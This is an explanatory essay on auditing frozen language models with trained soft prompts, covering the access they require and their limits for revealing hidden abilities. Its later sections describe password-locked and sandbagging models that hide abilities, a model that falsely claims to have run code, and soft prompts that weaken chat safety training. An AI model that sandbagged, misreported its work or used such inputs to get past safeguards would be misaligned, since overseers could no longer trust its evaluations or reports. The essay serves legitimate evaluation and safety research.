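# Auditing a fixed AI model with trained inputs, and the access this requires

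## What does it mean to audit a fixed model by changing only its inputs?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria chosen in advance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists independent testing of developers' claims about their products as one use of audits. The auditor can be a regulator or someone a regulator employs. Auditors of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly type in questions and read the output. They can also train the input while leaving the model unchanged. To do this, a computer adjusts the numbers that enter the model, step by step, until the model shows the behaviour under investigation or the search stops making progress.

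Suppose a developer sells a model that used to give usable instructions for breaking into the control systems of power stations. After complaints, the developer announces that it has removed this ability, and a regulator sends an auditor to check. The auditor may not alter the model, because the regulator wants to know about the version customers are using now. The auditor asks for the instructions in forty different ways, and the model refuses each time. These refusals don't establish that the ability is gone. Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* that a prompt that brings out an ability shows the model has it, but when a prompt fails, a different one might still work.

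### From a sentence to a gradient

Before a model can process a sentence such as "Dante was born in Florence", software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each word here is probably one token, but a rarer name would be split into several. The model represents each token in its vocabulary with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In BERT-base, a small, older model from Google, each embedding has 768 numbers.

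The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them with the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next, which is called next-token prediction. For example, after "Dante was born in", a model that has learned the fact gives "Florence" a high probability. To produce a longer answer, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step.

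The loss measures how far a prediction falls from a target. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so if "Florence" gets a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and if it gets 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each of a chosen set of quantities changed slightly. Developers train a model by computing the gradient for the weights and moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can also produce a gradient for the input embeddings, called the input gradient, which shows how the loss on "Florence" would change if the vector for "born" were slightly different. An auditor can use the input gradient to adjust those vectors without changing the weights.

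### Where "only the input changes" stops being true

An auditor who wants to know whether a model holds such facts can press for them in several ways, which lie on a line running from the keyboard inward. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared the ways nearest the keyboard on BERT, which fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting the next token. To get at people's citizenship, the hand-written prompt was "X is ___ citizen", clumsy but serviceable. An automatic search through the vocabulary for the five tokens that worked best produced a string with the words "badminton pieces internationally representing" in it. Zhong and colleagues dropped the vocabulary altogether and trained five vectors that did not have to match the embedding of any word. Over 41 kinds of fact, the hand-written prompts recovered 31.1% of the answers, the searched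 text 42.2% and the five trained vectors 47.6%. (Not all of that gain is knowledge stored in BERT. Zhong and colleagues showed that trained prompts also pick up patterns from the facts they train on.)

Such a sequence of trained vectors is called a soft prompt. In the running example, the auditor would put a few vectors in front of "Dante was born in" and adjust them until "Florence" becomes likely. The auditor would train the same vectors on hundreds of people and birthplaces at once, so that they cannot simply encode one city.

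Soft prompts work because a network will process any vector of the right length, whether or not it corresponds to a word. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict the flips of coins with random biases. They then looked for a prefix that would prepare a network for one particular coin, which landed on one side 20% of the time. The only tokens were heads and tails, so they could try all 64 possible prefixes of length six. A prefix of six trained vectors did better than the best of these.

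It is still fair to say that a soft prompt changes only the input, although no customer could type it. Its vectors enter the model where embeddings do, and the model computes every later activation with its own weights.

The claim does not hold for prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning*. This method also puts trained vectors at extra positions in front of the text, but in every layer. With a soft prompt, the model computes the second-layer activations at those positions from the layer below, whereas in prefix-tuning the auditor sets them directly. The resulting internal state may be one that no input, typed or trained, could produce. Training vectors in every layer also improved performance. On a task of turning restaurant data into sentences, GPT-2 with a full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with at best 62.2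 when Li and Liang trained vectors in the embedding layer alone.

Activation steering goes a bit further in. Here somebody adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model is processing the text, at whatever layer and position seems useful. Even then the weights do not move. They move only with fine-tuning, which continues the training of the model itself on new examples. (Adapters, small trained modules that developers insert between the layers, are an awkward case: the old weights stay, but new ones join them, and it is hard to call the result the same model.)

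Keeping the weights fixed is therefore a looser condition than changing only the input. Prefix-tuning and steering keep the weights fixed but change more than the input, so an auditor who reports leaving the model untouched should say which condition they mean.

### Why leave the weights alone?

If the auditor in the power station example fine-tunes the model on two hundred sample instructions and the model then produces instructions, the developer can easily reply that the auditor has just taught it to. Fine-tuning can add an ability, so the auditor has tested a different model from the one on the market. Nordby gives this as the reason for preferring soft prompts to adapters and to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and folds them into the weights. He rules out prefix-tuning for the same reason. That seems a little harsh, since prefix-tuning changes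 no weights, but it does give the auditor ways to control the model that its input does not offer.

There is some evidence for the worry. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour to see whether a model that already had the behaviour in hidden form would pick it up more easily. One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tends to claim that it has run code when it has not. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that bring this out, but none that make the model lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated only a random 5% of the numbers that fine-tuning would normally adjust, the model reached 64% of the fully fine-tuned score for invented code runs and 0% for the other two behaviours. When they updated all of the numbers,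 this difference disappeared, so an auditor using ordinary fine-tuning could not have told which behaviour was there before.

The same experiment also shows that fine-tuning can help auditors if they restrict it and compare the result with a control, in which the same procedure is applied where the behaviour is believed to be absent. Kane and colleagues did not test their method against others in a realistic audit, so it is unclear how practical it is. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) is one formal treatment of the distinction between teaching a model something and bringing out what it already has.

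Coin experiments by Genewein and colleagues also suggest that, at least in a toy setting, changing a network's weights can produce behavior that an input cannot. They took a network trained on coins of every bias and tried to make it predict optimally on a mixture of two coins, one with a bias of 0.2 and the other of 0.8. No soft prompt could do this, but changing the weights could.

These are reasons to try the method, but it still needs testing. A soft prompt is also trained, and it can store information of its own. Genewein and colleagues got good predictions from untrained networks using only soft prompts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used prefix-tuning to examine GPT-2, acknowledges a similar risk that the prefix learns the task on its own.

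### A cheap way to adapt models

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed soft prompts to save storage, not to audit models. A company that fine-tunes a model for many tasks has to keep a full copy for each task. For the largest version of Google's T5, each copy contains 11 billion numbers, while a soft prompt five vectors long contains 20,480. Their method simplified prefix-tuning by training vectors only at the input layer. Li and Liang had found this too weak in GPT-2, but the weakness turned out to depend on model size. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller versions of T5 and matched it in the largest. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, offer the intuition that a larger model needs a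 smaller push. This is encouraging for audits of large commercial models, though the language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE are quite different from a hidden ability to attack power stations.

Before freezing T5's weights, Lester and colleagues trained them further, for up to 100,000 steps of ordinary text continuation, which an auditor of a fixed model cannot do. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text broken up by special markers, and with that training alone, only two of its five sizes responded well to soft prompts. On many tasks, some of the others never produced a valid answer. The largest version gave strong results even without the extra training, and models trained on next-token prediction from the start should not have the problem in this form. Still, when a soft prompt fails, the cause may be how the model learned to process its input rather than a lack of ability.

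Researchers began auditing models with trained inputs early on, though they didn't call it auditing. Zhong and colleagues published their study of facts in BERT in the same month that Lester and colleagues published their paper. Zhong's group was doing basic research with no regulator in mind, but they asked what a model holds if nobody changes it, which is also an auditor's question. Nordby later proposed soft prompts explicitly for safety evaluations, by developers and by outside evaluators with permission. He suggested measuring how far a behaviour is from the model's default by counting the trained vectors needed to produce it.

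### The model and the product around it

Customers rarely use a model by itself. They use a deployed system, which combines the model with the developer's standing instructions, filters that block certain questions or answers, and tools such as web search. The forty refusals in the power station case could have come from any of these parts. The model might no longer be able to write the requested instructions, or it might still be able to write them while a filter blocks the request. An auditor using only the ordinary product cannot tell which. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make this one of their main criticisms of audits limited to inputs and outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that such guardrails can hide the upper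 limit of what the model can do.

A soft prompt is fed directly into the model, so it can test the developer's claim to have removed the ability. If it elicits the instructions and the controls reveal no problems, the regulator has a reason to doubt that claim. Whether a customer could get the same instructions by typing into the product is a separate question that requires tests on the whole system. Regulators may care about both questions, particularly if the developer also plans to release the weights, since people could then run the model without the filters on the developer's servers.

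How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some further signals, such as the probabilities of tokens, and white-box access opens the internals, including gradients, activations or weights. Usage varies at the edges: Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both count a limited view of activations as grey-box. For trained inputs these three categories are too coarse, and it helps to break access into six kinds, the access ladder:

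1. Text in and out, as any customer has.
2. Token probabilities: the number behind "Florence", and behind the tokens that lost to it.
3. The auditor's own embeddings, which the model accepts as input in place of text.
4. Input gradients, which the developer's computers return to the auditor.
5. Activations, to read or to change.
6. The weights themselves.

To train a soft prompt in the usual way, an auditor must be able to supply input embeddings and receive the gradients with respect to them. Charnock and colleagues class input embeddings as grey-box access and gradients as white-box access, so the method needs both. The auditor does not need a copy of the weights, as long as someone who has them runs the calculation.

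## How is an input trained against a model whose weights stay fixed?

To train a soft prompt for the birthplace example, an auditor goes through these steps:

1. Choose a target behaviour and a loss. Here the behaviour is naming the right city, and the usual log-probability loss will do.
2. Collect several hundred people with their birthplaces, and set some aside as held-out data.
3. Create k vectors of d numbers each, where d is the length of the model's own embeddings, and put them in front of the embeddings of the sentence.
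4. Run the model forward on a batch of sentences and compute the loss.
5. Work back through the layers to find the gradient of the loss for the k vectors.
6. Move the k vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the loss stops falling or the budget runs out.
8. Run the model with the finished vectors on the held-out people.

Step 5 uses the weights but doesn't change them. The vectors enter at the first layer and the loss is computed after the last, so the computer has to calculate how a small change in a vector would spread through every layer in between, which depends on the weights.

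Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the objective in nearly this form:

P̂ = arg min over P of (1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | P, xᵢ; θ)

P is the table of k × d numbers that the auditor trains. N is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the i-th sentence and yᵢ is its target answer. θ is the model's weights, and p(yᵢ | P, xᵢ; θ) is the probability the model gives to the answer when its input is P followed by the embeddings of the sentence. If the answer has several tokens, their log-probabilities are added, each computed given the tokens before it. Σᵢ sums over the examples, and "arg min over P" picks the P that makes the average loss smallest while θ stays fixed. Training only gets near this minimum, and P̂ is the table it ends with.

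### One update, with numbers

If k = 10 and d = 4,096, a typical embedding length for a model with about 7 billion weights, P holds 40,960 numbers, or one for every 170,000 or so weights. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up about 80 kilobytes and the model about 14 gigabytes.

Suppose the developer keeps the weights and runs the calculations, while the auditor works from outside with batches of 32 people.

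| Stage | Auditor sends | Developer's computers return |
|---|---|---|
| Forward run | 40,960 numbers, 32 sentences, 32 answers | the average loss, one number |
| Backward run | nothing more | the input gradient, 40,960 numbers |
| Update | nothing (the auditor does this alone) | nothing |
| Final test | the finished vectors and the held-out sentences | the model's answers or their probabilities |

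Suppose one of the 40,960 numbers is 0.120 and its entry in the gradient is 0.8, so raising the number would raise the loss. With a learning rate of 0.005, the simplest update rule subtracts 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, and the number becomes 0.116. The auditor applies the same rule to the other 40,959 numbers and sends the new vectors back for the next round. Most researchers use a more elaborate rule, such as AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients. Khashabi and colleagues made 2,000 such updates per prompt, and Lester and colleagues made 30,000.

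### The number of vectors

Lester and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors on every size of T5. Most sizes needed more than one vector to do well but gained little beyond 20. The largest did well with one, and the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that it scored the same with 5 vectors as with 150.

In Nordby's measure of how far a model is from a behaviour, k is the smallest number of vectors needed to lower the loss to a chosen threshold. When there is no obvious threshold, he looks for the point where adding another vector barely lowers the loss.

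This count depends on how long the auditor trains. Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained soft prompts on models from which developers had tried to remove information, and doubled the number of vectors, up to 16, whenever training failed. With at most 3,000 updates per attempt, they needed an average of three to about six and a half vectors, depending on the model and the data. When they allowed 10,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. A distance of five vectors therefore means little unless the number of updates is also reported. Longer prompts can also look worse than they are. On a path-finding task, Nordby got a slightly higher loss with 64 vectors than with 16 in two of his three models, possibly because he had to stop training early.

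Kane and colleagues had a similar difficulty choosing what share of the numbers to let fine-tuning change. They planted hidden behaviours in copies of a model and compared each copy with a control. For most behaviours, the gap between the two was widest when they trained 3–10% of the numbers, but for leaving a task half done it was widest at 10–50%. When they trained too few, neither model learnt anything. They therefore tried a range of percentages on both the copy and the control, and an auditor could do the same with k.

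### Starting values and learning rate

The auditor can start training from random numbers, the embeddings of common words or the embeddings of the possible answers. Lester and colleagues found that in smaller versions of T5, starting from the answers worked best and random numbers worst, while in the largest the choice made no difference. *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry* (2023), which is about expanding a user's abbreviations into full phrases, found that starting values mattered more than prompt length or learning rate, and that names and topics from the user's life worked best.

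That advice is useful for building a product, but following it in an audit can spoil the test. A soft prompt that starts from the embedding of "Florence" contains the answer before training begins. Lester and colleagues found that such words are often still the nearest words to the vectors after training. Starting from real words also requires a little more access, because the table of embeddings is part of the weights. Either the auditor gets a copy of the table or the developer looks up the words.

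Different random starts lead to different soft prompts, and some starts fail. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues restarted a run with new random values up to ten times before it worked. One success in ten attempts shows that a working prompt exists, but the control should then get ten attempts too.

The learning rate sets how far the vectors move at each update. If it is too high, the loss jumps around, and if it is too low, training ends before the loss has fallen far enough. One experiment in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) used 0.0001, while Lester and colleagues used 0.3, but the update rules were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Nordby warns that the right settings may change with the task and the length of the prompt. If an auditor has tried only one learning rate and failed, that is weak evidence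 that the model lacks the ability.

### One answer or many examples

The birthplace audit trains one soft prompt on hundreds of people. Chen and colleagues instead trained a separate soft prompt for each answer, which they call an extreme case of prompt-tuning. A soft prompt trained this way could easily contain the whole answer. An answer of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most about 300 bits, while the soft prompt's 40,960 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold more than 600,000. Chen and colleagues did get models to output strings of random characters this way. Success with a single target therefore shows that some input makes the model produce that text, but it shows very little about what information the model's weights already contained.

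When one prompt is trained on many examples, the auditor can test it on people who were not in the training data, whose birthplaces the vectors can't have stored one by one. A correct answer could still come from a general pattern of the kind Zhong and colleagues found, such as people with Italian names tending to be born in Italian cities, so the auditor still needs a control.

An auditor would do better to use one held-out set to decide when to stop training and another for the final test. Lester and colleagues used the same examples for both, which slightly inflates their scores. A stricter test uses a different kind of example. When Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions about school textbooks, soft prompts scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer. Across six such changes of subject or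 source, soft prompts did better in four and slightly worse in two. The researchers suggest that a method that leaves the weights alone has less opportunity to memorise quirks of its training examples.

### Matching another set of probabilities

Sometimes the auditor has no list of right answers. Suppose a developer has retrained a chatbot to be more cautious, and the auditor wants to know whether an input alone can bring back the way the earlier version wrote. The earlier version is then the reference model, and the target is its whole set of probabilities for the next token. The usual loss for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

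KL = Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, q(v) is the probability of v in the reference model, and p(v) is its probability in the fixed model with the soft prompt. The sum is zero when p and q agree on every token. The auditor averages the sum over many positions in many texts and trains the vectors as before.

The target can also come from the same model under different conditions. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a blog post about Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, describes training four vectors to imitate the effect of the typed instruction "Be concise." The vectors closed 97% of the gap in KL divergence between the model without the instruction and the model with it.

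Results of this kind give the percentage of a gap that a prompt closes, rather than right or wrong answers, and they cover everything about the output, including style and mistakes. They are informative about a model's general behaviour but can hide a rare one, because a prompt that closes 97% of the average gap may miss the few cases the auditor cares about. The method also requires both models' probabilities for all tokens, and the models must share a vocabulary.

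### Where the vectors go

In a model that predicts the next token, each position draws only on the positions before it, so vectors at the front can affect how the model processes the entire sentence. The model can combine vectors at the end with the sentence only when it produces the answer. Lester and colleagues put their vectors at the front, Chen and colleagues put theirs at the end, and Nordby points out that they can go anywhere, including the middle.

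A second version of the Gemma experiment placed the vectors inside short phrases such as "Be ___." or "Please ___." and varied the phrase during training. The effect on the output was about the same, with 99% of the gap closed, but the model explained the vectors differently when asked. For the vectors at the front, one of its answers was "Rewrite." For the vectors inside a phrase, it answered "Be concise."

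This is encouraging for auditors, since vectors that take the place of a word are closer to something a customer might type. But the evidence covers only three target behaviours in one small model. On the third, a brooding literary style, vectors inside a phrase closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for vectors at the front. The model also explained that style partly by naming people who don't exist. For the first two behaviours, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* could check the explanations against a known instruction, which an auditor looking for hidden behaviour won't have.

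### Conditional soft prompts

An ordinary soft prompt gives the model the same vectors every time. Nordby wanted to vary the request, for example to get chess moves typical of a strong or a weak player, so he trained small networks that turn a list of conditions, such as the players' ratings, into soft-prompt vectors. A separate network with one hidden layer of 128 units produces each vector. In the path-finding task, the conditions were the numbers of wasted and invalid moves. This lets an auditor train on paths of every quality and then request one with no wasted moves.

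The gradient reaches the vectors as before, and the auditor then backpropagates it into the small networks. The auditor can do this last step on their own computer, so conditional soft prompts need no new kind of access. However, the developer has to return more data per update, because each example in a batch has its own conditions, and so its own vectors, and needs a separate gradient. For 32 examples, this is about 1.3 million numbers instead of 40,960.

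The auditor also trains far more numbers. With two conditions and ten vectors of length 4,096, the small networks contain about 5.3 million, although only 40,960 enter the model for any one example. This makes the worry about stored answers more serious, but in the chess task the networks receive the ratings and not the moves played so far, so they can't work out the next move by themselves. If an auditor fed in richer conditions, such as an assessment of the position, the networks might contribute to a good move. Nordby doesn't claim that the technique can get anything from the model that an ordinary soft prompt can't. He notes that an ordinary one, with the conditions typed out next to it, could often do the same job, and he offers the networks as a convenience for building tests.

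### Why words are harder to search for

Customers type words, so an auditor may prefer a trained input made of words. Genewein and colleagues could try all 64 of their strings of heads and tails, but ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁴⁵ combinations, too many to try them all.

Searching for words is difficult mainly because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. An auditor who trains vectors can follow the gradient in small steps, but the smallest change in a word search is a switch to another word, whose embedding may be too far away for the gradient to reliably predict the effect of the change. The number of combinations is only part of the difficulty, since ten vectors have even more possible settings.

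The gradient can still narrow the choice of words. A program can use a single gradient to estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if it replaced the current one. The program then runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the one that does best. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, point out that these extra runs quickly add up to a lot of computation. Their method keeps a set of vectors that can take any value, and gives the model the real words nearest to them. It computes the gradient at those words but uses it to update the vectors. After enough small updates, a vector ends up closer to a different word.

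Wen and colleagues used this method to find short descriptions of pictures, among other things, and it worked well. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) got worse results with it on the smallest T5 model in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best soft prompt got 62% right, while the best string of words got 38%, the same as no prompt. They attributed the low score to the search failing to converge. So an auditor learns even less from a failed search for words than from a failed soft prompt. A successful search for words is more useful than a successful soft prompt, because a customer could type the result and the auditor can try it on other models. A soft prompt fits only the embedding space of the model it was trained on.

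### Turning a soft prompt back into text

Training vectors is easier than searching for words directly, but replacing each trained vector with the nearest word usually destroys the effect. Patel and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of real words are scattered so thinly through a space with very many dimensions that a trained vector is likely to be far from all of them. Rounding it to the nearest one loses most of what training added.

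The nearest words can also be misleading, so an auditor can't treat them as a translation of the soft prompt. Khashabi and colleagues picked 62 texts unrelated to the task, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. They then trained soft prompts for five classification tasks, such as telling good film reviews from bad, with an extra term in the loss that kept the vectors close to one of these texts. The nearest words reproduced the irrelevant text almost perfectly, and on average accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with unrestricted soft prompts. The effect was stronger in larger models. Khashabi and colleagues produced these prompts on purpose, and an auditor's own prompt will rarely spell out a false instruction. The nearest words can even be informative. When Lester and colleagues trained on a set of questions of which about a fifth concerned science and nature, words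 like "science" and "technology" turned up often.

Asking for readable words during the search doesn't solve the problem either. Patel and colleagues tried this with film reviews and a small version of GPT-2. Without the requirement, the search found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81% accuracy. With it, the search found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which may be more probable English but is no more informative, and accuracy dropped to 71%.

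Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a second model to translate soft prompts into written instructions. They made soft prompts of 20 vectors for 539 language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, paired each with the written instructions for its task, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama to produce the instructions from the vectors. On 96 new tasks, the translations, used as ordinary typed prompts, scored 0.22 on average for overlap with the right output. This was roughly 32% of the soft prompts' score of about 0.70.

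The original human-written instructions scored only slightly higher than the translations, so most of the loss seems to come from putting the task into words rather than from poor translation. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples can pick up the expected format and many small regularities missing from the instructions. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translations describe the task and not how the model solves it, because the written instructions used for training described only the task.

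Fluent translations can also be wrong. One soft prompt made the model sort film reviews into five grades from terrible to great, but the translator described it as sorting messages into invitations, requests to retweet and information. Before putting a translation in a report, an auditor should therefore enter it into the model as a prompt and check whether it produces the same behaviour.

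## Can trained inputs reveal abilities and behaviour that a model does not normally show?

The auditor in the power station case has to distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that still has it but doesn't show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well across typical inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do the task well with at least one reasonable prompt, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words into English, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not.

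A soft prompt could be either kind, since its vectors can hold part of the dictionary as well as the request to translate. Most of the researchers below who looked for hidden abilities used typed prompts or trained the model's weights. There is less direct evidence on soft prompts, and it comes mainly from small models.

### Measuring the distance to a behaviour

Nordby ran the most direct test. He calls his count of the vectors that a behaviour needs its conditional distance:

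C = min { k : L(k) ≤ T }

L(k) is the loss on held-out data after training k vectors, and T is the loss that counts as success. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is close to what the model does anyway, and ordinary users may stumble on it. If it takes hundreds, only a very specific input will bring it out. None of his tasks had an obvious threshold, so he mainly used the point of saturation instead:

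S = min { k : L(k) − L(k+1) ≤ ε }

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. (The online version of the paper prints the subtraction the other way round. Read literally, that condition holds whenever the loss falls, however steeply, which can't be what he meant.)

Nordby ran most of his tasks on Pythia, a family of open research models, in versions with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. These are some of the losses for the largest of the three:

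| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeating one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating five tokens | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.024 |
| Repeating nine tokens | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Predicting eight tokens ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Finding a path on a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |

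Ordinary prediction was included as a case where soft prompts should fail, because training had already focused heavily on this task. They did fail, with a best gain of 0.02 in any of the three models on web text from a different collection. A large gain on the original text would have worried Nordby, since it might mean that the model had learned something subtly different from prediction.

In the opposite case, where the task was to repeat a single token, one vector brought the loss down to 1.81 in the smallest model and 0.158 in the largest. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 16% and 85% for the right token. With four vectors, all three models gave the right token a probability close to 100%. This fits Lester and Constant's idea that a larger model needs less trained input to steer it.

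The nine-token string was "the great and terrible meowster jones", and it took 64 vectors to make the models repeat it reliably. The number was probably this high partly because of the message's length. The phrase was the same in every example, so the vectors had to supply the phrase as well as make the models repeat it, much as Chen and colleagues' vectors carried random characters.

The loss can appear to saturate too early, as the five-token row shows. Going from 4 to 16 vectors lowered the loss only from 1.56 to 1.40. An auditor who took this for the saturation point would have stopped just before the loss fell almost to zero. Nordby attributes this to unstable training and expects that better settings and more compute would have smoothed the curve. He also tried only a few lengths, so even where the curve is smooth, he can place S only within a range such as 4 to 16.

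### When a short distance leads nowhere

In the skipping task, the model has to predict the token eight places further on instead of the next one. By the saturation measure, this behaviour is close to the largest Pythia model, since the first vector delivered most of the improvement. But the distance was short because the vectors could achieve little on this task. The loss of 7.10 means an average probability below 0.1% for the right token. That is better than the loss of about 10.8 from an even guess over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, but Nordby saw no obvious pattern in the output and suspects that the vectors mostly pushed the model towards common tokens.

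Path-finding is harder to judge. The model reads a small grid with blocked squares and has to write out moves from one point to another. A loss of 0.544 corresponds to an average probability of about 58% for the right move, against 25% for an even guess among four directions. Even a perfect solver couldn't reach zero loss, because there is often more than one good route, and the loss doesn't measure how often the moves reached the goal. Nordby argues that success would imply that the model can track the board. An auditor would want the same run on a network with random weights before accepting that, because Genewein and colleagues got good predictions from untrained networks using only soft prompts.

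For chess, Nordby used the two smaller models and up to 1,024 vectors. In the smallest model, the loss fell from 2.99 with no vectors to 1.11 with 64 and 0.994 with 512, where it levelled off. In the 160-million-parameter model, it was still falling slowly at 1,024. Yet even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby thinks the models may have no significant chess ability, only fragments of mechanisms that the vectors can use to improve surface features such as the format of a move. He also allows that some ability may exist but that the notation he used kept the vectors from reaching it.

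At 1,024 vectors, the small networks that turn the players' ratings into a soft prompt contain about 68 million trained numbers, nearly as many as the 70 million weights in the smaller model. An auditor who reports a distance should therefore also report the loss and look at what the model produces.

### Undoing chat training

The task closest to a real audit used TinyLlama, an openly released model with 1.1 billion weights. It comes in an original version and a version tuned for chat, which is slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Nordby trained soft prompts to make the chat version predict ordinary text as the original does.

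Without any vectors, the loss was 2.3342 for the chat version and 2.3097 for the original. With 64 vectors, the chat version's loss fell to 2.2935, below the original's loss without vectors. Nordby also trained soft prompts on the original, which was the reference model, and its loss fell to 2.2848. Part of the gain was therefore unrelated to chat training, because the vectors also adapted both models to a new collection of text. With vectors on both models, the gap between them shrank from 0.0245 to 0.0087, so the soft prompt undid roughly two thirds of the measured difference.

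The prompted chat model still drifted into dialogue far more often than the original. Nordby's sample outputs also suggest that trained inputs can weaken safety training. He sees the result as further evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow, which seems reasonable for this one small model. But the difference in average loss was tiny initially, and it reveals very little about any particular behaviour that the chat training had suppressed.

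### The argument that nothing can hide from the gradient

Nordby makes the bolder claim that no feature of a model's implementation can stay hidden from soft prompts, because gradient descent was able to train the model. He argues that every useful component must lie on a path that a gradient followed during training, and that the auditor's gradient passes back through the same layers.

The input determines which routes through a network gradients can follow. Suppose a developer trains a model to use an ability only after a password. The training examples with the password activate the routes to that ability, so gradient descent can build and refine it. But the auditor starts without the password. Many networks contain units that output exactly zero until their input passes a threshold, and below the threshold a small change in that input doesn't change the output. If such units block every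 route to the ability, the input gradient for it is zero and doesn't show the auditor how to change the input to reach it.

Large language models have many parallel routes, so a block as clean as this may be rare. Experiments are needed to find out how much signal leaks past a real lock, because the argument from training doesn't settle it.

Even with a non-zero gradient, training can settle on a poor solution, because the gradient only shows which direction lowers the loss from the vectors' current values. This sometimes happened in Nordby's repetition runs, and he acknowledges that the outcome may depend on the path training takes. He adds in a footnote that if a model had somehow resisted its original training, soft prompts trained in the same way might fail too. As Genewein and colleagues showed with coins, changing the weights can also produce some behaviours that no soft prompt can.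 It seems safer to say only that an ability is harder to hide from a soft prompt than from a list of typed questions.

### Models built to hide an ability

The natural way to test this is to use a model with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

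They did this by training the model's weights. On programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one part of a subject also tended to recover performance on the rest. When they had no demonstrations and could only mark the model's attempts as right or wrong, they still recovered most of the programming ability. They did worse on mathematics, because the imitated model was so weak at it that there were few right answers to reward.

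These locks may have been easy to open. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that were given it afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that their models are poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompting. Opening one of them with a soft prompt would therefore be only weak evidence that the method works, but failing to open one would count heavily against it.

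A later test model is probably more suitable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) starts from a password-locked model and adds circuit breaking, which trains the activations, and not only the answers, to differ when the password is missing. This is assumed to make the lock harder to get around. The paper's method changes the model's computation, not just its input, by intervening on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. To find the right heads without the password, the method writes the first words of the model's answer for it. This step works through the input and partly recovers the suppressed ability. Since a few ordinary words can do that, trained vectors would probably have some effect too, but this still needs to be tested.

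#### A game with real uncertainty

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed the advantage that researchers have over auditors when they already know which model is hiding something. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (performed below their true ability) on some tests unless they received a password. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

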